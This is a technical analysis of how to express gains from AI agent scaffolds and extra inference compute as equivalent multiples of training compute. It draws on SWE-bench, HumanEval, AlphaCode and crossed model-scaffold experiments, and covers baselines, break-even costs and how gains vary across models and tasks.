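For a given score gain, halving the slope (the number of points that tenfold training compute adds) squares the compute-equivalent gain (CEG). A 10-point gain is equivalent to multiplying training compute by about 3, 10 or 100 if tenfold compute adds 20, 10 or 5 points, respectively. A large CEG can therefore mean that the technique is very good or that scores on the benchmark rise slowly with training compute.

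Minerva, a version of Google's PaLM model fine-tuned on scientific text, shows how far this can go. Davidson and colleagues fitted log-linear curves to plain PaLM's scores and got these CEGs:

| Benchmark | Fine-tuning | Fine-tuning and majority vote |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MATH (competition problems) | 1,700 | 1,200,000 |
| GSM8K (school word problems) | 5 | 6 |

They consider some of their Minerva estimates implausibly high and suspect that the log-linear model doesn't describe the scaling well. For fine-tuning on MATH, the first shortcut gave only a lower bound, "more than 67", because the 8-billion-parameter Minerva beat the 540-billion-parameter plain PaLM.

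The estimate also depends on the model family. Davidson and colleagues first estimated the CEG of step-by-step prompting from PaLM, and got about 9 on several benchmarks and over 67 on one. But the largest PaLM model had too little training data for its size, which made scaling look weak. They then repeated the estimate with a family of Anthropic models that probably didn't have this problem, and got a CEG between 1.2 and 2 on seven of eight benchmarks. The second set of benchmarks also involved less mathematics, which explains some of the drop.

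On the eighth benchmark, a set of algebra questions, the larger plain model scored lower than the smaller one, so the slope was negative. The formula therefore gave a CEG of 0.05, which would mean that the prompt hurt performance, although it had improved the score. Davidson and colleagues call that figure meaningless.

### SWE-bench has no usable baseline

Aschenbrenner's SWE-bench figures for GPT-4 are about 2% alone and 14%, the low end of his range, with Devin. The log-linear formula uses the difference in points, not the ratio, so this sevenfold increase in score does not mean that the scaffold is worth seven times the training compute. A rise from 2% to 14% has the same CEG as a rise from 62% to 74% if the slope is the same, although the second increases the score by only about a fifth.

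Calculating the compute-equivalent gain (CEG) requires knowing how quickly plain models improve on SWE-bench as training compute grows. The published scores are too low and too few to show this. With keyword retrieval and a single call on the full benchmark, GPT-4 Turbo resolved 1.31% of issues, Claude 2 resolved 1.96%, and Claude 3 Opus resolved 3.79%. The developers have not disclosed these models' training compute.

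Suppose, for illustration, that Claude 3 Opus had ten times Claude 2's training compute. The slope would then be 1.83 points per tenfold increase in compute. SWE-agent raised GPT-4 Turbo from 1.31% to 12.47%, a gain of 11.16 points, so its CEG would be 10^(11.16/1.83), or more than a million. The result is this large almost entirely because the baseline is nearly flat.

The lower-bound shortcut doesn't help either, because it requires a plain model known to have used more training compute than the scaffolded one. GPT-4 Turbo in SWE-agent beat every plain model in those early tests, but nobody outside the companies knows whether any of those models used more training compute than GPT-4 Turbo.

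C′ may not even exist. In Claude 2's best run, keyword retrieval found a file that needed changing for only 35% of issues. More training doesn't help a model edit a file that isn't in its prompt, unless it memorized the file during training or a fix elsewhere also works. The plain model can therefore score at most perhaps 35–40%, and probably no amount of training compute would bring it to the scores above 60% that agents later reached on Verified. A longer prompt would raise this limit, but it would also change how the system manages context, which is part of what the scaffold does.

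For these reasons, the CEG of an agent over a plain model on SWE-bench is undefined, and the 12-point improvement cannot be converted into training compute. Davidson and colleagues gave no CEG for many other agent scaffolds on similar grounds.

### Comparing one agent with another

Davidson and colleagues suggest using a simpler agent as the baseline instead of a plain model. For SWE-bench, the baseline could be mini-SWE-agent, and C′ would be the training compute a larger model would need in mini-SWE-agent to match the original model in a better scaffold. Both scaffolds let the model open files and run code, so the baseline score is well above zero and rises as models improve.

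They noted in 2023 that little data of this kind existed. The ideal experiment would run both scaffolds, under the same token and time limits, on several models from one family whose training is known and compute-optimal. It would need at least three models to check the shape of the baseline curve. Their baseline scores should be well away from 0% and 100%, and should range from below to above the smaller model's score in the better scaffold, so that the estimate doesn't depend on extrapolating the curve.

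None of the comparisons in the previous section meets these conditions. The closest are the scores Guo and colleagues collected for successive Claude models. On Verified, moving Claude 3.7 Sonnet from mini-SWE-agent to SWE-agent with additional tools raised the score by 10.4 points. Keeping mini-SWE-agent and switching to the next model, Claude Sonnet 4, raised it by 12.1 points, so the better scaffold raised the score almost as much as one model release did.

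Turning this into a CEG would require knowing how the two models' training compute compares. The CEG is about 7 if Sonnet 4 used ten times as much, and 1.8 if it used twice as much. If Anthropic used about the same amount and improved the training methods, the CEG can't be calculated, because the scores don't show how compute affects performance.

Open-weight families with published sizes and training data would solve this problem, though their smaller models may score too low on SWE-bench to be useful. The result would also be narrower than the original CEG, because it would measure what a better scaffold adds to a simple one and leave out the value of being able to open files and run code at all.

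### Different answers at different scales

A CEG can also depend on model size, even when the data are good. Suppose plain models score 40% at 10²⁴ operations and gain 10 points with every tenfold increase in compute, while scaffolded models score 50% at 10²⁴ and gain 20 points for the same increase.

| Training compute | Plain | In the scaffold | Extra compute a plain model needs to catch up | Compute the scaffold saves at the plain score |
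| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10²⁴ | 40% | 50% | 10x | 3.2x |
| 10²⁵ | 50% | 70% | 100x | 10x |

The last two columns use two definitions that Davidson and colleagues consider equally valid. The first, which they chose, is how much more compute a plain model would need to match the one with the technique. The second is how much less compute a developer could use with the technique and still match the plain model. They give the same result if the technique is equivalent to multiplying compute by the same factor at every scale, but here they differ by a factor of three at 10²⁴ and ten at 10²⁵.

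*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) deals with this by making the CEG a function of compute. If training by an old method takes compute C, the new method matches it with C/f(C), and any single multiplier is the value of f at one C. This is the second definition, so in the example f is 3.2 at 10²⁴ and 10 at 10²⁵. According to the paper, such a multiplier can seem to grow over time because developers train larger models, even if neither method changes. A forecaster who measures a scaffold's CEG on a small model and applies it to a large one assumes that f is constant.

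Davidson and colleagues calculated each CEG at the scale used in the original paper and avoided extrapolating to larger models. Those scales differ between techniques, so even comparing two of their CEGs may be misleading.

### Which results get reported

The published CEGs are also likely to be higher than those in a random sample. Researchers choose benchmarks on which their technique does well, and they are more likely to compare their system with a larger plain model if their system beats it. Without such a comparison, Davidson and colleagues often could not calculate a CEG.

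For each benchmark, they keep the highest CEG from the available pairs of models, unless they have a specific reason to reject a pair. This is reasonable for lower bounds, because if a technique is worth more than 5x and also more than 20x, the second bound is more informative. But the highest of several noisy estimates tends to be too high, and if the CEG varies with scale, this rule selects the scale where it is highest. As one exception, they use the best plain baseline when a paper has several, which tends to lower the estimate.

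They argue that although each estimate is noisy, together they suggest gains equivalent to increasing training compute by one or two orders of magnitude. Averaging reduces random errors, but it doesn't remove a bias that most of the estimates share, such as one caused by selective reporting or badly scaled baselines. There are also very few scaffold estimates to average.

### Logit scores and capability indices

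Percentage points are a poor unit near 0% and 100%, where scores can't keep rising or falling at a steady rate. One alternative is the logit scale, which Gundlach and colleagues used and which has no upper or lower limit. A log-linear fit then assumes that each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the odds of success by the same factor.

Switching from points to the logit scale changes the CEG little when the score with the scaffold lies between those of the two plain models. For LATS on HumanEval, using the reruns by Kapoor and colleagues, the CEG falls from 2.6 to 2.2 with the April 2024 setup and from 1.6 to 1.5 with the June 2023 versions. The change is much larger when scores are near zero. For SWE-agent on the full SWE-bench, with the same invented assumption about the two Claude models, the CEG falls from more than a million to about 3,000. Both figures still depend on that assumption,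 because a better scale doesn't supply the missing baseline data.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, took this approach further by placing models and benchmarks on one scale. Epoch AI uses the same method for its Epoch Capabilities Index. Their formula is

score = σ(α(C − D))

C here is the model's capability, not compute as it was above. D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α measures how sharply scores on that benchmark respond to capability. The function σ is the inverse of the logit, so a model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. They fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks.

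To connect capability to training compute F, they used

C = k ln F + b

where b reflects the quality of the training methods. They estimated k from three families of LLaMA models, Meta's open-weight series, because models in a family share a training recipe. Combining the two formulas gives a CEG for a scaffold that raises the logit of a score by L:

CEG = exp(L / (αk))

This replaces the unknown compute of GPT-3.5 or Claude with a slope from models whose training compute is known. For example, on SWE-bench Verified with GPT-4o, SWE-agent scored 23.2% and Agentless 38.8%, so L is 0.74. The paper's text gives no α for SWE-bench, but we can estimate a rough value from two models that ran in SWE-agent. GPT-4o has an estimated capability of 1.77, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scored 63.2%, has 2.22. The logit of the score rises by 1.74 over 0.45 units of capability, so α is about 3.9. With the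 average k of 0.168, switching from SWE-agent to Agentless has a CEG of about 3.

This estimate is more reasonable than a million, but still weak. The value of k ranges from 0.12 to 0.20 across the LLaMA families, so the CEG ranges from 2.6 to 5. The value of α is less certain. It comes from two models and two runs whose settings probably differed, and the capability estimate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet assumes extended thinking. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models do better on Verified than their overall capability predicts, which makes α too large here and the CEG too small. If the true α is half as large, the CEG is about 10.

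Ho and colleagues assume that k is the same at every scale, but say they lack the data to test this. When most models score near zero on a benchmark, its estimated difficulty is uncertain and probably too high. Ho and colleagues also tried replacing the S-shaped curve with a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%, and it fitted the scores about equally well. With the straight line, a model at 0% could have any capability below a certain level, so a gain that starts from zero again has no definite CEG.

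Ho and colleagues left the many specialised SWE-bench scaffolds out of their data. Systems built for one benchmark rarely have scores on others, and including them could produce capability estimates that don't reflect a model's general ability. The CEG of 3 for Agentless is therefore a calculation their index was designed to avoid, because it treats a gain on one benchmark as a gain in general capability. A proper estimate of the scaffold's effect would require running the same model in it on at least four of their benchmarks, the minimum they require for any model, and comparing the resulting capability estimate with the one for the model without the scaffold.

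## What the extra inference compute buys

A compute-equivalent gain (CEG) covers only training compute. Davidson and colleagues estimate the compute needed to run each technique separately, and it can differ widely between techniques with similar gains. Toolformer, a model fine-tuned to use a calculator and a search engine, has a CEG above 20 on some benchmarks and takes no more compute to run than before. Using a verifier to choose among 100 candidate solutions to a maths problem has a CEG above 26, but Davidson and colleagues estimate that it takes 200 times as much compute as generating a single solution.

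The larger model in the comparison also takes more compute to run. In compute-optimal training, model size and the amount of data both grow with the square root of training compute, so ten times the training compute gives a model about √10, or 3.2, times as large. Each query then takes about 3.2 times as much compute.

### The 80-fold estimate for LATS

Davidson and colleagues estimate that LATS uses about 80 times the inference compute of a single answer on HumanEval:

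8 levels × 5 candidates × 2 calls = 80

They assume that the search tree is up to eight levels deep and that the model writes five programs at each level. Each program takes two calls, one to write it and one to reflect on it, and both calls use the same number of tokens.

In the LATS paper, eight is the number of search rounds, not the depth of the tree. At five programs a round, the total is still 40 programs. But the model may need more than two calls per program, since it writes the program, rates it and reflects on it if it fails. Three calls per program would make 120 calls, plus one to write the tests. Later prompts are also longer because they include earlier failures and reflections. A full search could therefore use well over 80 times as much compute as one answer.

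LATS stops searching when it finds a solution that succeeds, which lowers the average number of calls. With two calls per program, a search that ends after the first round takes 10 calls. If 80% of problems ended there and the rest ran for all eight rounds, or 80 calls, the average would be 24. On HotPotQA, where 50 rounds of five branches allow at least 250 nodes, Zhou and colleagues found that successful searches expanded an average of 67 nodes. That figure excludes failed searches, which run to the limit.

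On HumanEval, early stopping seems to save less. At the prices Kapoor and colleagues recorded, LATS cost about 70 times as much as a single answer with the April 2024 version of GPT-4, 120 times as much with the June 2023 version, and around 200 times as much with GPT-3.5. One likely reason is that when a test the model wrote is wrong, the search continues even after the model has written a correct program. Prices are only a rough guide to compute, but they suggest that 80 is about right and not an upper limit.

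### Three measures of a scaffold's gain

People who report that a scaffold "improves performance" may be answering any of three questions:

- How much does the score rise, whatever the cost?
- How much does it rise compared with spending the same inference compute in another way?
- How much cheaper does a given score become?

A scaffold's benefit can be measured as the points it adds regardless of cost, the points it adds at equal cost, or the money it saves in reaching the same score. Only the last two measure efficiency. Suppose a model scores 40% with one answer, which costs 1 cent, and 60% in a scaffold, which costs 10 cents. Sampling ten plain answers and selecting one also costs 10 cents but scores 55%, and reaching 60% this way would cost 20 cents. The scaffold then adds 20 points if cost is ignored but only 5 at equal cost, and it halves the cost of scoring 60%.

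LATS does well on HotPotQA by the first two measures. With GPT-3.5, it beat a single ReAct attempt by 31 points and the best of 250 attempts by 21. More attempts would probably not have closed this gap, since going from 50 attempts to 250 raised the ReAct score only from 38% to 42%. However, an equal number of attempts doesn't mean equal compute, because LATS also uses tokens for ratings and reflections. Zhou and colleagues give token counts only for the tree searches.

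On HumanEval with GPT-4, the retry methods that Kapoor and colleagues tried scored higher than LATS at a small fraction of the price.

### Repeated sampling

The simplest way to use more inference compute is to run the same system again, so any more complicated scaffold should beat repeated runs that use the same amount of compute. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) tested how much repetition alone helps by running DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, an open-weight model, up to 250 times on each SWE-bench Lite issue in the Moatless Tools scaffold. Each sample was a complete agent run, so the experiment measures what repetition adds to an existing scaffold.

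A single run resolved 15.9% of the issues. With 250 runs, at least one patch passed the hidden tests for 56% of the issues. The best system at the time, which combined GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, resolved 43% with one attempt.

Brown and colleagues call the share of problems with at least one correct sample "coverage", which for code is the same as pass@k. They found that it often follows this formula, where k is the number of samples and a and b are constants fitted to the data:

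coverage ≈ exp(a × k^b)

Fitting the formula to the results for 1 and 250 runs gives a value of about −1.84 for a and −0.21 for b. With these values, the formula predicts 26.9% for five runs, compared with a measured 29.6%. Over the whole range, coverage rose by about 17 points for each tenfold increase in runs. A new scaffold that uses ten times as much compute as one Moatless run would therefore need to add more than about 17 points to beat repeated runs with perfect selection, at least for this model and benchmark.

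Repetition can also make a cheap model competitive with expensive ones. In this comparison, all three models used Moatless Tools on the 300 Lite issues:

| Model | Runs per issue | Issues resolved | Total cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct | 5 | 29.6% | $10.80 |
| GPT-4o | 1 | 24.0% | $39 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1 | 26.7% | $51 |

DeepSeek's 29.6% assumes perfect selection. A user who chose one of the five patches at random would be back at about 15.9%.

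The saving also depends on the task and the model. Brown and colleagues compared two Llama-3 models, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, at equal inference compute. On three sets of maths problems, the small model with more samples always had higher coverage. On CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems, the large model almost always did better. Models from the Pythia family, which probably saw less code in training, solved no CodeContests problems even with 10,000 samples per problem.

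### Having a correct answer and selecting it

On MATH, Llama-3 8B's coverage rose from 82.9% with 100 samples to 98.4% with 10,000. Brown and colleagues then tried to select the correct answers without knowing the solutions, using majority votes and a reward model (a model trained to score answers). With the same hundredfold increase in samples, the best improvement in accuracy from any of these methods was from 40.5% to 41.4%.

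Majority voting stops improving here for the same reason as in Agentless. The extra coverage comes from problems that the model rarely answers correctly, so the correct answer is not the most common one.

Tests make selection easier for code, but even the benchmark's own tests can be unreliable. Brown and colleagues found that for 11.3% of the issues in SWE-bench Lite, the tests gave inconsistent results when run repeatedly on the same patch. Retrying many times raises the chance that a wrong patch passes such a test, but their results were similar when they excluded these issues.

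*Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (Li, Choi and colleagues, 2022) tests large-scale sampling under a strict limit on submissions. It reports n@k, the share of problems solved when the system generates k programs but submits only n of them. The paper usually sets n to 10, because programming contests penalise wrong submissions. Pass@k is the special case in which the system may submit all k programs, so it is an upper limit on n@k.

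AlphaCode first runs the programs it generates on the examples in the problem description and discards those that fail. It then groups the remaining programs by how they behave on further inputs and submits one from each of the ten largest groups, so that it doesn't waste submissions on programs that do the same thing. The best model solved 34.2% of the problems with at most ten submissions.

The AlphaCode scores that Kapoor and colleagues cite rise by roughly 5 points for each tenfold increase in samples between a thousand and a million. Grouping seems to contribute little at the lower end of this range. In the figures that Davidson and colleagues collected, the 1-billion-parameter model with 1,000 samples scored 12.4% without grouping and 12.2% with it, presumably because the filter based on the examples had already done most of the selection.

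AlphaCode's results also let us compare training and inference compute directly. With a million samples, the 300-million-parameter model beat the 9-billion-parameter model with 1,000. The larger model took about 100 times as much compute to train, so Davidson and colleagues give the additional sampling a CEG of more than 100. But the smaller model generated 1,000 times as many samples, each using about a thirty-first of the compute. If the samples were equally long, it used about 33 times as much inference compute per problem.

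### Scores under a limited budget

Repeated sampling is a baseline for one scaffold at a time. To compare several, *SWE-Effi* (Fan, Vasilevski and colleagues, 2025) measured how many issues each resolved as its budget grew. It tested five scaffolds with three inexpensive models on 50 issues from SWE-bench Verified.

Their token-budget score is the area under a curve. For every budget from zero to two million tokens per issue, the curve gives the share of issues that the system resolves within that budget, and the score is the average height. An issue that takes 500,000 tokens therefore counts as 0.75 of an issue, and one that takes more than two million counts as zero. They calculated a similar score for model running time, with a limit of 30 minutes. These are the results for Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model:

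| Scaffold | Resolve rate | Token-budget score | Time-budget score | Average tokens per issue |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agentless | 48.0% | 46.7% | 29.9% | 67,000 |
| AutoCodeRover | 38.0% | 37.1% | 33.1% | 76,000 |
| OpenHands | 34.0% | 22.7% | 30.7% | 352,000 |
| SWE-agent | 28.0% | 21.8% | 19.7% | 481,000 |
| Agentless-Mini | 28.0% | 27.5% | 27.2% | 43,000 |

Without a token budget, OpenHands resolved three more issues than Agentless-Mini, a reduced version of Agentless that calls the model only twice per issue. That small lead is weak evidence that OpenHands is better, but OpenHands also used eight times as many tokens, a difference too large to ignore. Under the token budget, Agentless-Mini resolved more issues.

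Agentless ranks first under the token budget. It ranks third under the time budget because it makes about 83 model calls per issue. Fan and colleagues turned off parallel processing to make the timing fair, but Agentless could write many of its patches at the same time. The time score therefore understates its speed for users who can run calls in parallel.

Failed runs can use much of the compute. SWE-agent read an average of 8.1 million tokens per issue with GPT-4o-mini and resolved 10% of the issues, compared with 0.19 million tokens and 12% with Llama-3.3 70B. Fan and colleagues report that SWE-agent's failed runs with GPT-4o-mini used over four times as many resources as its successful ones. Stopping after a success saves nothing on failed runs, so a scaffold also needs a way to detect when a run is stuck.

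### Larger budgets for newer models

The models in these experiments are old or small, and newer ones may use extra compute better. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models from OpenAI and Anthropic, from Claude Opus 4 to GPT-5.4, on five benchmarks with much larger compute budgets than usual. All the models ran in the same simple loop, which replaced old history with summaries, and could submit up to 999 answers per run. In half the runs, the scaffold showed the model whether each answer was correct.

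The table shows the average gain from raising the token budget from its usual level to the largest one tested. Where published budgets vary, the usual level is the upper end of their range. The last column converts the gain into points per tenfold increase in tokens, assuming the score rises linearly with the logarithm of the budget.

| Benchmark | Token budget | Gain in points | Points per tenfold increase |
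| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SWE-bench Pro | 16 million to 30 million | 0.3 | 1 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 7.3 million to 10 million | 1.3 | 9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million to 10 million | 11.7 | 12 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 to 5 million | 11.9 | 6 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 to 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

McFadyen and colleagues conclude that raising budgets beyond the usual level would improve scores little on the two software benchmarks. This is convincing for SWE-bench Pro, where nearly doubling the budget hardly changed the score. It is less convincing for Terminal-Bench, where the budget grew by only 37% and all six models were still improving at the limit. Terminal-Bench scores rose at a rate of about 9 points per tenfold increase in budget, close to the rate on FrontierMath. Both rates are uncertain, because the first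 comes from a small budget increase and the second from only 12 problems.

Extra submissions helped more than extra tokens on SWE-bench Pro. Submissions after the first raised the share of tasks with at least one correct submission by 16.0 percentage points when the model learned whether it was right, and by 12.7 points when it did not. Three or four submissions were enough for 90% of this gain. Without feedback, models that reached a correct answer tended to keep it, so users should get much of the improvement by taking the last answer.

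McFadyen and colleagues also compared one long run with ten shorter ones at the same total budget. On SWE-bench Pro, a run of up to 30 million tokens solved 67.3% of tasks on average. Ten runs of 3 million tokens together solved 70.1%, counting a task as solved if any run succeeded. Splitting the budget therefore added only 2.8 points, even with perfect selection. With total budgets below about 23 million tokens, the single run did better.

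Repeated sampling is therefore less likely to outperform the simple loop here than the 2024 results might suggest. A newer model can use one long run to test its work, revise it and try another approach, which gives it some of the benefits of starting again. On all five benchmarks, newer models tended to gain less from splitting the budget across several runs. But because every model used the same scaffold, these results can't show whether a more elaborate one would use the tokens better.

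### When a larger model would be cheaper

Whether a scaffold saves compute overall depends on how many queries the system answers. The following illustrative example uses the estimate of 2×10²⁴ operations for training GPT-3.5 and assumes that a plain query takes 2×10¹⁴ operations, about what a model with 100 billion parameters needs to process 1,000 tokens.

Suppose that a scaffold makes each query 80 times as expensive, and that a plain model with ten times the training compute reaches the same score. The larger model's queries cost 3.2 times as much as the small model's. For N queries, the totals are:

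Scaffold: 2×10²⁴ + N × 1.6×10¹⁶

Larger model: 2×10²⁵ + N × 6.3×10¹⁴

They are equal when N is 1.8×10²⁵ / 1.54×10¹⁶, or about 1.2 billion.

| Queries | Total with the scaffold | Total with the larger model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 million | 2.0×10²⁴ | 2.0×10²⁵ |
| 100 million | 3.6×10²⁴ | 2.0×10²⁵ |
| 1.2 billion | 2.1×10²⁵ | 2.1×10²⁵ |
| 10 billion | 1.6×10²⁶ | 2.6×10²⁵ |

The break-even point depends heavily on the assumptions. A scaffold that multiplies compute per query by 10 instead of 80 uses less total compute up to about 13 billion queries, and one that multiplies it by less than 3.2 always uses less. If the scaffold is equivalent to only 2.6 times the training compute, as the HumanEval reruns with the April 2024 setup suggested for LATS, the break-even point falls to about 200 million queries. Longer tasks also lower it. If the plain system needs a million tokens per task, as coding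 agents sometimes do, a scaffold that multiplies compute per task by 80 breaks even after about 1.2 million tasks.

A similar calculation works with AlphaCode's real model sizes. Training took about 6.5×10²² operations for the 9-billion-parameter model and about 6×10²⁰ for the 300-million-parameter model. If each program is 500 tokens long, the small model with a million samples per problem uses about 2.8×10¹⁷ more operations per problem than the large model with 1,000. The small model therefore uses less compute for training and sampling combined up to about 235,000 problems.

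The amount of inference compute hardly matters when the goal is to show a capability once. In the illustrative example, one scaffolded query uses 1.6×10¹⁶ operations, about a billionth of the extra compute needed to train the larger model. Davidson and colleagues note that many more people can afford such techniques than can afford to train a frontier model. Someone assessing whether a model could help with a cyberattack should therefore consider its score regardless of how much inference compute it uses, because a single success may be enough. McFadyen and colleagues recommend also measuring performance at low budgets, to estimate what people with fewer resources could do.

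When a capability is served widely, inference soon accounts for most of the compute. A service with 100 million queries a day would pass the break-even point of 1.2 billion queries in 12 days, after which the larger model would use less compute overall. The developer could postpone this by using the scaffold only for hard queries. If 5% of queries used it, the average query would take about 5 times as much compute as a plain one, and the break-even point would rise to about 50 billion queries. To do this, the developer would need a reliable way to tell which queries the plain model will get wrong, which is much the same problem as selecting the right answer from many samples.

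## Whether a gain holds for other models and other tasks

The break-even calculation assumed that a scaffold matches a larger model on every query. But a widely used service gets many kinds of queries, and developers often replace the model inside a scaffold. A larger training run tends to help with most tasks, so a scaffold is comparable to extra training compute only if its gain is similarly broad.

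### When the better scaffold depends on the model

Suppose two models solve these shares of a benchmark in two scaffolds:

| | Scaffold X | Scaffold Y | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model A | 40% | 50% | 45% |
| Model B | 60% | 50% | 55% |
| Average | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Scaffolds X and Y are equally good on average, but switching from X to Y raises model A's score by 10 points and lowers model B's by 10. If tenfold training compute adds 10 points for either model, the switch is equivalent to multiplying training compute by 10 for A and by 0.1 for B, so no single multiplier describes either scaffold.

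Statisticians call this an interaction. To measure it, they predict each score from the model and scaffold averages alone, then subtract the prediction from the actual score. Model A is 5 points below the overall average and the two scaffolds have the same average, so the prediction for A is 45% with either scaffold. A actually scores 40% with one and 50% with the other, which gives interaction residuals of −5 and +5 points. The residuals would all be zero if each scaffold added the same number of points to every model.

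### Four models in four scaffolds

Measuring interactions requires a crossed design, which runs every model in every scaffold. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Fail*, did this with four models and four general-purpose scaffolds. They matched the tool permissions, budgets and stopping conditions, but each scaffold kept its own prompts, tools and control loop. Their coding test consists of the 45 issues in SWE-bench Verified that annotators thought would take an experienced developer at least an hour. Each combination attempted each issue four times, and these are the average resolve rates:

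| Model | DeepAgents | OpenCode | Pi | Codex CLI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash Preview | 31.1% | 32.2% | 35.6% | 36.1% |
| MiniMax M3 | 31.1% | 62.8% | 52.2% | 30.6% |
| Kimi K2.7 | 15.6% | 48.9% | 42.2% | 10.6% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 15.0% | 22.2% | 25.0% | 26.7% |

DeepSeek beats MiniMax in Codex CLI, but MiniMax scores nearly twice as high as DeepSeek in OpenCode. A test with only one scaffold could therefore rank either model higher. Rankings on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard also depended on the scaffold.

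The evidence that different models do better in different scaffolds is weaker. DeepSeek did better in Codex CLI than in OpenCode by 7 runs out of 180, and Qwen by 8, so either difference could be due to chance. MiniMax did better in OpenCode by 58 runs. The table clearly shows that the size of the gain depends on the model. All four models did better in OpenCode than in DeepAgents, but the gain was 1 point for DeepSeek, 7 for Qwen, 32 for MiniMax and 33 for Kimi. If tenfold training compute added 10 points for every model, switching from DeepAgents to OpenCode would be equivalent to multiplying training compute by 1.3 for DeepSeek and by over 2,000 for Kimi.

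Differences between models account for 34% of the variance in the 16 scores, differences between scaffolds for 34%, and interactions between the two for 32%. On SWE-Bench Pro V2, where the models solved nearly everything, interactions accounted for only 11% of the variance in average scores.

### Failing to run and failing to solve

A run can fail because the agent never produces a usable answer or because the answer is wrong. To measure the first kind of failure, Zhang and colleagues use the valid completion rate, the share of runs that end normally and produce output the grading program can evaluate. On the coding test, that output is a patch that applies to the codebase, whether or not it fixes the bug.

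| Model | DeepAgents | OpenCode | Pi | Codex CLI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash Preview | 99.4% | 99.4% | 94.4% | 99.4% |
| MiniMax M3 | 47.8% | 95.0% | 87.2% | 70.6% |
| Kimi K2.7 | 25.6% | 95.0% | 96.1% | 39.4% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 80.6% | 88.9% | 92.2% | 98.3% |

DeepSeek almost always finished properly but resolved at most 36% of the issues, so its failures were mostly wrong answers. Kimi in Codex CLI failed to finish properly in three out of five runs. The cause of some of these failures is visible in the logs. For instance, DeepAgents recorded nearly twice as many runtime errors with Kimi as with MiniMax, and none with Qwen.

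MiniMax scored 32 points lower in Codex CLI than in OpenCode, partly because fewer of its runs were valid. In Codex CLI, 70.6% of its runs were valid, and 43% of those resolved the issue. If 95% had been valid, as in OpenCode, and the same share of valid runs had succeeded, the score would have been about 41%. Invalid runs therefore account for about 10 points of the gap, and worse solutions account for the other 22. This split is rough because the runs that broke off may have been on harder issues.

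The interaction residuals that Zhang and colleagues report are for valid completion:

| Model | DeepAgents | OpenCode | Pi | Codex CLI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash Preview | +19.8 | −11.5 | −14.4 | +6.2 |
| MiniMax M3 | −8.9 | +7.1 | +1.4 | +0.3 |
| Kimi K2.7 | −20.0 | +18.2 | +21.4 | −19.7 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | +9.1 | −13.9 | −8.4 | +13.2 |

For example, Kimi averages 64.0% across the scaffolds, Codex CLI averages 76.9% across the models, and the overall average is 81.8%. The prediction for Kimi in Codex CLI is 64.0 + 76.9 − 81.8, or 59.1%. The actual rate is 39.4%, 19.7 points lower.

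Some residuals are misleading. DeepSeek completed 99.4% of its runs in OpenCode, but its residual of −11.5 there suggests a bad match. The residual is negative because the averages predict a completion rate of 111%, which is impossible. Residuals also depend on which models are in the comparison. Without DeepSeek, MiniMax's residual in OpenCode falls from 7.1 to 3.3. Kimi's pattern is more convincing because its completion rate ranges from 26% to 96%.

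A model can complete every run in a scaffold that suits it poorly. On ClawMark, a benchmark of simulated office work that gives partial credit, Kimi completed every run in Codex CLI but scored 12 out of 100. In DeepAgents it scored 59, though it completed only 53% of its runs.

### The same scaffold on other tasks

The gain can also change with the task. These are MiniMax's average scores on all six benchmarks that Zhang and colleagues used:

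| Benchmark | OpenCode | Codex CLI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SWE-bench, the 45 long issues | 62.8 | 30.6 |
| Terminal-Bench 2 (command-line tasks) | 39.6 | 34.6 |
| VitaBench (customer services) | 49.4 | 45.1 |
| LOCA-Bench (tasks with a very long context) | 21.0 | 87.0 |
| ClawMark (office work) | 69.6 | 58.5 |
| AgentSkillOS (producing files with a library of skills) | 93.5 | 36.4 |

OpenCode doubles MiniMax's score on the SWE-bench issues but cuts it by three quarters on LOCA-Bench. This reversal is far too large to be due to chance, and Codex CLI was the best scaffold on LOCA-Bench for all four models. The difference on VitaBench may be small partly because Zhang and colleagues turned off the scaffolds' own tools there.

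Some scaffolds are still better overall. For the three models that ran on all six benchmarks, OpenCode reached 87% of the best score available from any of the four scaffolds, compared with 77% for Pi, the next best. This measure counts only credit from valid runs. OpenCode stayed first when Zhang and colleagues left out any one model or benchmark, so it is a sensible default for anyone who must choose one scaffold. But the advantage can be 30 points on one task and negative on another, so it can't be treated as a fixed multiplier.

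### Fifteen tasks on tau-bench

GPT-4o's 27-point change on a customer-service benchmark comes from a smaller crossed comparison in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*. The benchmark is tau-bench, and the comparison covers three models and the four scaffolds that come with it. Each combination had one attempt at the same 15 retail tasks, and the table gives the number solved:

| Scaffold | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-4o |
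| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tool calling | 11 | 10 | 10 |
| Few-shot (adds worked examples) | 11 | 8 | 9 |
| Act | 10 | 9 | 10 |
| ReAct | 8 | 7 | 6 |

GPT-4o ties with Sonnet in the act scaffold and finishes last in ReAct, but the differences are so small that they could easily be noise. An identical repeat of Sonnet's tool-calling run solved 13 tasks instead of 11. That change of 13 percentage points is half the gap between GPT-4o's best and worst scaffolds, which is the largest gap for any model. None of the three models showed a significant difference between its best and worst scaffolds, and the paper presents the results only as estimates.

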